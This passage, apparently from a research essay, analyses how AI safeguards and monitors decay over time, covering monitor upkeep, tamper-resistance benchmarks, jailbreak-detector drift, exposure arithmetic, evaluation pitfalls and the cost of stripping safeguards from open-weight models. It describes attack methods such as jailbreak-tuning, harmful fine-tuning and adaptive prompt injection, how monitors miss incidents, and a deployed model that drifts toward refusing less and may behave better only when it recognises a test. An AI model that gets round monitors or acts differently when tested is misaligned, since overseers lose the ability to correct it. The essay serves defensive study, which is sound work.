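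Monitorability still seems to be declining overall. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. A developer whose monitor relies on a model's written reasoning can't assume it will work as well on the next model.

### What the upkeep involves

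Staff have to keep collecting new examples of misuse, running them through the monitor and adjusting the threshold when the number of alarms changes. After each model upgrade, they also have to retrain the probes and check how much the written reasoning still reveals. Guan and colleagues promise that OpenAI will publish the results of such checks with each new frontier reasoning model as long as monitoring written reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy.

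Monitoring needs several kinds of specialist. Anthropic says its safeguards team includes experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. A company that keeps its engineers but loses its investigators may get alerts that nobody can interpret.

Drills test whether the whole monitoring process works. A company can insert realistic harmful cases into live traffic without telling the reviewers, then record how many they find and how long they take to respond. This also gives reviewers more cases to find, which may help them stay alert. Testing only the software does not test the reviewers. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and clarified three days later that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

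### Can automation do the upkeep?

Automated monitors solve part of the attention problem, because people get bored and no team could read 481 million transcripts. They can also find mistakes that people have overlooked. For example, OpenAI's accidental grading had affected several released models before a new automated system detected it.

But automation mostly changes what people need to check. Anthropic's automated search missed the transcripts that contained the January incident, and staff found them only while gathering files for another purpose. An AI monitor can also become outdated as requests change. If it relies on written reasoning, it becomes less effective as that reasoning reveals less. Anthropic acknowledges that people who review flags still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

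Automation could reduce the staff needed for monitoring, perhaps from hundreds who read alarms to a few who test the monitor. Those few would matter more, because a broken monitor produces no alarms, and neither does a week with nothing to catch. Staff can tell the two apart only by regularly sending the monitor cases it should catch.

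## How to measure decay

Sending a monitor known cases of misuse shows whether it works today. To learn how fast a safeguard decays, testers have to attack it repeatedly, with larger budgets and on later dates, and plot the results.

### Two curves instead of one score

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against each of two safeguards on release day. When testers spend ten times as much, 3% of attacks succeed against safeguard A and 80% against safeguard B. A year later, at the original budget, 60% succeed against A and 4% against B. Although their release-day scores are the same, A suits a model that well-funded attackers will target and the developer will soon replace, while B suits one that has to withstand poorly funded attackers for years.

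Plotting attack success against budget on a single day gives that day's C(t), the budget at which success reaches the level that counts as defeat. Plotting success against calendar date at a fixed budget shows the decay. A developer can extend the budget curve before release by running a longer attack. This is worth doing because, as Zloczower and colleagues conclude, resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. The calendar curve is harder to get because nobody can test a safeguard against next year's attacks.

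### The tamper resistance integral

*TamperTest* measures the budget curve for attackers who retrain an open-weight model. It fine-tunes the model on biology material for 500 steps and tests it every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP's hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. If n is the number of training steps so far and N is the total, the tamper resistance integral is

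TRI = ∫ Safety(n) × Capability(n) dn, from n = 0 to N.

This is the area under the curve of the product. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the steps (the area divided by N). The table shows this average for three invented models, calculated by joining the test results with straight lines.

| Model | Safety during the attack | Capability | TRI | Average of safety and capability |
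|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 until step 400, then falls to 0.30 at step 500 | 0.60 | 0.396 | 0.630 |
| Y | falls from 0.70 to 0.30 by step 100, then stays there | 0.60 | 0.204 | 0.470 |
| Z | 0.90 throughout | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.525 |

For X, the product of safety and capability is 0.42 up to step 400 and falls to 0.18 at step 500. It averages 0.42 over the first four intervals and 0.30 over the last, so the TRI is (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.396. Testing only before and after the attack would give X and Y identical results, although X resisted for much longer. Z ranks last by this product, but would rank above Y if safety and capability were simply averaged.

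Among eleven real models, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini scored highest at 0.358, and the Llama model protected by TAR scored lowest at about 0.15. Size did not predict the score. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights scored 0.334, higher than both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The TAR model's average safety of 0.917 means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

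The integral is better for spotting large differences than small ones. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended one 0.316, a difference of 0.005, but changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model was also a slightly newer version than the one the defence was built on. A more basic problem is that every step before a model's safeguards fail improves its score, while an attacker only cares about the final model. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the whole curve, including the step where it crosses the danger level.

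### What TamperBench adds

*TamperTest* tries four sets of training data with one learning rate. TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, searches for the settings that work best for each attack. It also measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, while *TamperTest* measures whether the model knows hazardous facts.

Two of its nine attacks are accidental and fine-tune the model on harmless data, one by changing all the weights and the other by using LoRA's small add-on. Another two do the same with harmful data, and a fifth uses harmful data in other languages. Three more are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. The last disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average harmfulness of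 0.84 out of 1. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was close behind, at 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker can do nearly as much damage without knowing the best method.

Hossain and colleagues limited lost ability to 10%, measured with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful model found some that were mostly broken. In one case, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro alone is a reasonable stand-in for general ability here, because when its score fell by at least 10%, the score on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

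The ranking was close, especially near the top. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all had worst-case harmfulness scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Post-trained Qwen3 models resisted slightly better than the purely pretrained versions, while the Llama models did the opposite. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

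TAR did better on the worst-case score than on the tamper resistance integral. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five hardened models. The rankings differ partly because TamperBench's 10% limit compares a model with itself just before the attack, so it ignores any ability lost earlier. The TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro at release, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues report this loss separately, and a fair comparison of defences would include both it and the worst-case score.

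### Judging safety together with ability

The same issue arises without an attacker. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers who study harmless fine-tuning often choose the training settings arbitrarily, so their safety results may come from models nobody would use. Businesses usually keep the fine-tuned version that does the job best, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing that version first and then measuring its safety.

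Their test of the SafeLoRA repair shows how much this matters. The table gives results for a Llama model trained on school maths and a Qwen model trained on science questions, each with eight billion weights. One SafeLoRA row shows the version with the fewest harmful answers, and the other shows the version with the highest accuracy.

| Version | Llama: accuracy | Llama: harmful answers | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: harmful answers |
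|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The Llama version with 2.5% harmful answers scored best on safety but had learned very little maths. The most accurate SafeLoRA version was nearly as safe and kept almost all the benefit of the training. On the Qwen model, the repair made both accuracy and safety worse.

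The choice of safety test can also reverse a conclusion. After maths training, the Llama model gave fewer harmful answers on one set of harmful requests and more on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether a fine-tuned model still writes coherent answers. They do this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a second model. If the perplexity is very high, a change in the safety score may only mean that the model can no longer answer coherently.

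### A detector left alone for nine months

Few researchers have measured decay over calendar time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and tested it, unchanged, on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

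An attacker who tries circulating jailbreaks at random would need about 500 attempts on average to succeed at the start and about 18 at the end, assuming every jailbreak the detector misses works on the model. By that measure, C(t) fell by 96%, even though the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues also tested a version that they retrained every week. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4% for an unchanged detector at the same rate of false alarms. This is close to a direct comparison of K(t) with C(t). The detector labelled the new requests itself, so the upkeep didn't require anyone to check them. Piet and colleagues warn that this method works only while jailbreaks change gradually, since a detector can't learn from a new kind of attack that it mistakes for a harmless request.

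The rates may not apply to current systems. People wrote all the jailbreaks, and the study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Attackers using automated search would probably produce a steeper decay curve. A developer can measure its own curve by keeping a frozen copy of its safeguards offline and attacking both the frozen and current versions every few months. The difference between the two results is the protection that upkeep has added since the freeze.

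### From a jailbreak to actual harm

A safeguard can fail some time before anyone is able to do serious harm with the model. Clymer and colleagues estimate that delay with an "uplift model", which calculates how much an AI assistant adds to the harm attackers would do anyway. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(s) f(s) ds

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(s) is the chance of success after s days of work, and f(s) describes how many days attackers are willing to spend. The uplift is R with the assistant minus R without it.

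Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

If an attacker can make one request a day to an unprotected assistant, and protection adds two days to each request, 30 requests take 90 days instead of 30. The attacker therefore has the same chance of success after 90 days with the protected assistant as after 30 days with the unprotected one. The table continues this example with invented chances of success.

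| Days the attacker will spend | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 90 | 5% | 30% | 10% |

If there are ten attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half lasting 90, the expected number of successes is 0.3 without an assistant, 2.0 with an assistant that has no safeguards, and 0.6 with one that has them. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift from 1.7 successes a year to 0.3. Multiplying these figures by D gives the expected damage.

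The same model can simulate a sudden failure. Clymer and colleagues start attempts on random dates and then release a universal jailbreak on a chosen day. From that day, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. An attacker who is partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster, unprotected rate. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk climbs after the jailbreak appears and levels off at a higher value.

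In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the level the hypothetical developer considers intolerable. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access. It therefore has two months to notice the jailbreak. If the jailbreak circulates privately for 75 days before the developer notices, a month-long repair finishes about two weeks too late. For this reason, the developer's testers keep searching for jailbreaks throughout the deployment.

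The three-month figure depends on assumptions about how attackers work that may be wrong. Clymer and colleagues chose the inputs for illustration and call their model a highly uncertain toy. It assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes famous. More importantly, the delay exists because the imagined attack takes weeks or months of work. If somebody could cause large-scale harm within days of getting a jailbreak, a one-month response would come too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

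### How much of the time is a system exposed?

A simpler calculation shows what response time does to exposure. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a jailbreak appears on average d days after each fix, and the developer takes r days to fix it. The system is then exposed for this share of the time:

r / (d + r)

With d = 60 and r = 3, the share is 3/63, or about 5%. If each fix takes 30 days, the share rises to 30/90, or about 33%.

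If fixing stops, the first jailbreak to appear stays open. When discovery happens at a constant rate, the chance that the system is open after t days is

1 − e^(−t/d)

With d = 60, the probability that the safeguard is exposed is 39% after 30 days, 78% after 90 and 95% after 180. So a safeguard that was exposed only 5% of the time under good upkeep will probably be exposed within two months of its maintainers leaving, and almost certainly within a year.

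Only the ratio of r to d affects the share, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the time attackers need. Faster attacks can therefore cancel out faster repairs. If automated search cuts d from 60 days to 6, a developer that fixes everything in 3 days is exposed 33% of the time, the same share as a developer that took 30 days when d was 60.

The response time has to include the days before the developer learns of the jailbreak. If attackers keep one secret for 40 days and the repair takes three, r is 43 and the exposure is 42%. Long gaps can also be worse than short ones that add up to the same total. Exposure of 5% is about 18 days a year. An attack that needs two weeks of uninterrupted access could fit into a single 18-day gap, but not into six three-day gaps.

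### Errors that make safeguards look durable

Testers often reuse a fixed, published list of attacks, which a developer may already have trained against. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they describe as vulnerable.

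Attacks on the weights can also be too weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short attack with little harmful data, and Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the defence kept the harmfulness of any tested model below 0.82. A developer that published only the weaker test would seem to have solved the problem.

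Comparisons based on a single random seed can mislead. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices, so changing it repeats an experiment with different choices. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) ran one attack on a Llama model with three seeds, which scored 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 on one measure of the attack's success. If a developer had tested last year's model with the third seed and this year's with the first, the attack would seem about a third less successful even if the safeguard hadn't changed. Qi and colleagues found that the order of the training examples alone could decide whether a defence seemed to work.

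Chance also affects individual answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same prompts repeatedly and recorded how often they switched between refusing and complying. The average rate was 7.8% at the least random setting and 19.4% at a commonly used one. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, a tester who asks once will usually record it as safe, but an attacker who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the answer.

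Researchers usually have another model judge whether answers are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such graders with human labels on 6,642 answers from five kinds of attack on four models. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The study used only answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmful, but people judged just 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. Some attacks generate thousands of answers and keep the one with the highest score, which makes them more likely to keep an answer that the grader has wrongly rated harmful.

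Hossain and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues also used StrongREJECT. Their harmfulness scores are probably more reliable than the 22% figure implies, because retrained models tend to comply openly and neither group selected answers for unusual scores. Flagging harmless answers as harmful makes safeguards look weaker than they are, but it can also hide decay if the size of this error changes over time. Suppose the grader reports 40% attack success two years in a row. If only half of the flagged answers are really harmful in the first year and all of them are in the second, true success has doubled from 20% to 40%. Having people label a sample of answers in every round would reveal this. The sample should include some answers the grader passed, because graders can miss harmful answers too.

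A safety classifier may do well on a published test because its developer trained it on the same prompts or very similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so some of the drop comes from their difficulty. Testers can avoid inflated scores by keeping some prompts private and regularly writing new ones.

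A safety test normally describes a model whose weights will stay the same until the next release. If a model changes its weights as it talks to users, the test gradually stops describing the model in use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses some security questions. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns that giving in pleases people. After six months, it refuses much less than it did in its safety test, although nobody attacked it.

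When the article appeared in January 2026, leading models did not yet learn from their conversations at scale. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic retest if it drifts further. Testing more often isn't a complete solution, because a model that learns from its conversations also learns from the tests and may start behaving better only when it recognises one. The article therefore expresses the hope that researchers can check after each update whether the internal features behind refusal are still there. No mature method for this exists yet. Even a good one would mainly detect the loss of known safety features, and a jailbreak can get past refusals while those features remain in place.

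### What a durability claim should state

A claim that a safeguard lasts should include the assumed upkeep and the date of the next test, as well as the threat, access, budget and horizon. The table shows example claims for two invented models.

| | Classifier on a served model | Filtered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Detailed help with biological weapons | Detailed help with biological weapons |
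| Access | Prompts only | Full copy of the weights |
| Budget | $30,000 and three months of work | $30,000, including data and computing |
| Horizon | Six months | Three years |
| Assumed upkeep | Daily search for jailbreaks, fixes within three days | None |
| Next test | In one month, or after any model update | In six months, or when a relevant dataset appears |

A developer often needs several such claims for one model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers assess safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because protections can differ between platforms and groups of customers. It also recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests. Without that figure, a developer could meet its durability claim by making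 its classifier block more and more requests.

The assumed upkeep should be specific enough for an outsider to check. A company that writes "We continuously improve our safeguards" hasn't told readers how quickly it fixes a jailbreak. In the exposure example, taking 30 days instead of three to fix one raised exposure from 5% to 33%. For an open-weight model, a later test can still show that the claim no longer holds. That result matters to businesses running the model and to a developer deciding whether to release the next one.

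## How long protection needs to last

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be good enough if other defences are ready by then. Suppose a filter keeps an open-weight model from helping with biological weapons for three years. That protection is much more valuable if governments use the time to improve disease detection and vaccine production. The period a durability claim covers should therefore depend on how long the other defences take to build.

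### What falling costs require

Suppose the cost of removing a safeguard falls by a factor r every year. A safeguard that costs C(0) to remove today will cost C(0)/r^t after t years. To stay beyond an attacker's budget B for a horizon of H years, it needs

C(0) ≥ B × r^H

Two trends make attacks that rely on computing cheaper. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third. If both trends apply in full, r is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. The table shows how much removing a safeguard would have to cost today for the safeguard to keep out an attacker with $10,000.

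| Horizon | Cheaper computing only (r = 1.4) | Both trends (r = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 years | $27,000 | $740,000 |
| 5 years | $54,000 | $13 million |

Published safeguards are far below these figures. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is probably the best-tested safeguard for an open-weight model. Undoing it costs roughly $200 in computing for a model with about seven billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues' estimate is even lower. To last three years at the slower rate, a safeguard would have to cost about 140 times that $200 to remove, and at the faster rate, 3,700 times.

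By the same formula, making a safeguard ten times as expensive to remove adds 6.8 years of protection if r is 1.4, but only 1.6 years if r is 4.2.

### The cost of training an equal model

No safeguard can make it more expensive for an attacker to get a model's capabilities than training an equally capable model from scratch, since the attacker could do that instead. That training cost is falling, so the most protection a safeguard can give is falling too.

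Evo 2, for example, is an open model with 40 billion weights, trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Researchers have used it to design a virus that infects bacteria. Training it cost an estimated $10 million. At the slower rate, training an equal model would cost $3.6 million after three years and $1.9 million after five. At the faster rate, it would cost $135,000 after three years and about $7,700 after five, so even a perfect safeguard would stop an attacker with $10,000 for less than five years. The $13 million in the table is more than Evo 2 cost to train, so no safeguard on that model could meet it.

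The true ceiling is probably lower. Much of what a model learns in training is irrelevant to any particular attack, so an attacker could train a narrower model for less. Another developer might also release an equally capable model without the safeguard, and then the attacker only has to download it.

### Weak points in the calculation

The two rates give very different answers, and it isn't obvious which to use. The faster rate suits the ceiling, because someone training a new model can use every improvement in training methods. The early history of large language models is also closer to the faster rate. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, a fall by a factor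 of about 3.2 a year.

Someone who repeats a known fine-tuning attack on a released model benefits less from these improvements because the model's size and design are fixed, so the slower rate seems closer for that attacker. But a smooth rate leaves out sudden drops, like those after Qi and colleagues found better settings for attacking RepNoise and TAR.

The calculation also covers only computing. An attacker on a filtered model depends more on getting the missing material, whose price doesn't follow the price of chips. The attacker also needs some skill in training models, although AI agents can increasingly do that work. For biological weapons, laboratory work may cost far more than computing. This helps keep out attackers with little money, but an extra $10,000 is unlikely to deter anyone who can afford the laboratory.

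Model size matters most for the result, and there is little data on it. Suppose the cost of removal grows with the number of weights N as

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights. Each training step on a model with ten times as many weights takes about ten times as much computing, so k is about 1 if the attacker needs the same number of steps. Removing the *Deep Ignorance* filtering would then cost about $2,000 for a model with 70 billion weights and $20,000 for one with 700 billion. The larger model would hold off the $10,000 attacker for two years at the slower rate and about six months at the faster one. To last three years, k would have to be at least 1.07 or 1.78, depending on the rate.

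The first measurements of the effect of model size conflict with each other (Rathi and Radford; Maiwald and colleagues). Both teams compared recovery as a share of the original training, but a smaller share of a much larger training run can still cost more in dollars. Neither team tested a model with more than three billion weights, so extending their results to models hundreds of times larger is mostly guesswork.

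### The adaptation buffer

If protection inside open models can only be temporary, one response is to try to stop dangerous models from spreading at all. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, sets out the usual argument for this:

1. AI is improving quickly, including at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point, these abilities could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen.
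3. Enough people want to cause such harm that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could be catastrophic.
5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore to prevent widespread access to the models.

Toner accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth, because policy can aim at two different targets. A rule about the most advanced models at any given time applies to a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year because the cost of reaching that ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

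The strength of this argument depends on how fast costs fall. If training a dangerous model costs $10 million today, the cost will stay above $100,000 for almost 14 years at the slower rate, which is long enough for restrictions to be useful by themselves. At the faster rate, it will fall to $100,000 in just over three years.

Toner instead proposes changing the fourth step by making society better at stopping attacks. She calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Defenders can lengthen it by testing for dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying their spread. Toner thought the buffer had already started for one such ability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this when she wrote.

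A safeguard in an open-weight model extends the buffer. If D is the time defenders need, W the warning they get before the first closed model has the ability, and L the further time before an open-weight model catches up, the safeguard has to last at least

H = D − W − L

If defenders need 24 months, get six months' warning and have another six months before open models catch up, the safeguard has to last the remaining 12 months. To hold off the $10,000 attacker for that long, it would have to cost between $14,000 and $42,000 to remove at release, much less than for a three-year horizon at the faster rate. But every open-weight model with the dangerous ability would need such a safeguard, since attackers will choose the one easiest to misuse.

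Bernardi and colleagues argue more broadly for adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. They sort the options by when they take effect. Their example is AI-written emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. A company can hide its employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence), or keep false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). All three would work even if the model's safeguards had failed or never existed.

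Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not always be enough. The buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together, and a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded more dangerous. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems beyond human control.

### How far open-weight models lag

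Leading open-weight models are about three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the ability and the test. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so the figure at release matters more to defenders.

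The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag in general ability, with open models an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

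These figures could be wrong in either direction. Companies may have had private models with the same abilities months before release, which would give the companies themselves more warning. Tests with public questions may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

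There is less evidence about biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the test's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

Safeguards on the leading open models have so far added almost nothing to the lag. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models. If H in the formula is close to zero, defenders have only the warning and the lag.

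### Whether anyone uses the time

Cybersecurity has already had one such buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, so that they could find flaws in their software first. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with the same kind of ability, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Its developer, Z.AI, added a small buffer by holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is long enough to update a browser but not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

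Finding vulnerabilities is only part of the work. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that the time will be wasted unless somebody decides which defenders need help first, turns the models into tools those defenders can use, and delivers them. The first organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly large American companies. Hospitals, water utilities and ports often have few security staff, and a faulty fix can shut down the systems they depend on. The paper proposes a government programme modelled on the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

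Events in the autumn suggest that the work was unfinished when the buffer ended. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the flaws. Both readings could be right, since defenders found and fixed many flaws before attackers had comparable models but needed more than five months to deal with the rest.

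If defenders don't use a buffer, that is a stronger argument for better planning than against safeguards, since they would have had even less time without one. But buffers have drawbacks, which are harder to justify if nobody uses the time. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricting a model delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims harder to check and gives an advantage to the organisations with access.

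### Harms without a ready defence

Preparing for some threats may take much longer than any likely buffer lasts. Toner suggests universal flu vaccines, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly increase production. If these take ten years, a six-month lag and a three-year safeguard leave more than six years without protection. For a threat with no foreseeable defence, D has no known value, so the formula can't give a horizon.

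Defenders can still reduce damage they can't prevent. Stockpiled masks and early detection can help without a vaccine for the particular disease, and Bernardi and colleagues' remedies apply after an attack has succeeded. These measures may not reduce the harm from the most lethal pathogens to an acceptable level. If they don't, a developer has a stronger reason not to publish the weights, or not to build the ability at all. But this only delays the problem if other developers can later reach the same ability at lower cost.

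Toner thinks having better AI than attackers can help defenders in some cases, and some people hope defenders will always have that advantage because the newest models are closed. But a better model doesn't install fixes in a water plant or run a vaccine trial by itself, and it helps less if attackers need only one success.

### False confidence

A visible safeguard can also lead people to put off other work. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, and people could travel freely inside the country. That success made it easier to overlook how unprepared the country was. Its vaccines were less effective than Western ones, and too few elderly people had taken them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

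In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give a similar warning about open-weight models. They argue that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

The concern is reasonable, but these are analogies and warnings, not measurements of how often AI safeguards make people neglect other defences. The opposite effect is also possible, because a developer that announces a dangerous ability and restricts access to it may alert people who would otherwise have done nothing. In June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview appeared, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren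 (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer believed such abilities could be kept from malicious users.

Developers can reduce the risk of complacency by publishing when they expect a safeguard's protection to end, along with its test results. Telling a health ministry that a filter should hold until the end of 2028 against an attacker with $10,000 to spend gives it a deadline, while calling the model "safe for release" suggests that the ministry has nothing to do.

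### Do defences outside the model last longer?

If safeguards in models only give people time to set up other defences, those defences should ideally last longer than the safeguards. A software fix seems to, because once someone has installed it, that flaw is gone from that computer, and attackers can't bring it back by waiting for cheaper chips. But programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, and a fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was.

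*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured how quickly a model could attack the Firefox browser using security fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model, GLM-5.3, produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took at most two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, which may mean that Chrome is better protected or that the attempts were not good enough.

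Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a published fix waits seven days for the next update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five days, and for longer if they postpone installing the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send and shortening the wait. In a hospital that updates its computers twice a year, the same flaw could stay open for months.

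Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order and customer before shipping. An attacker needs the physical product, so a cheaper or more capable AI model doesn't remove this obstacle by itself. Companies can also improve their checks at any time, as the developer of a served model can. But a list of dangerous sequences becomes outdated as scientists learn more and as AI models design sequences that resemble nothing on it. Attackers can also order from a company that doesn't screen, or that has stopped screening to save money. Screening would therefore probably become less effective without upkeep, though perhaps more slowly than a jailbreak classifier, because an attacker can test a classifier thousands of times a day but can't do the same with DNA orders.

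Other defences also need repeated work. Masks in a stockpile expire, backup generators need testing, and employees who learned to recognise fraudulent emails leave and need replacing. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, measure how well it works and start again. They warn that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

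The main advantage of these defences over safeguards in open weights is that people can repair them after a model's release. A hospital can install a fix released this week against an attacker who downloaded a model last year, and the fix works whether that model was filtered, stripped of its refusals or stolen.

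## Who maintains safeguards and what happens when they stop

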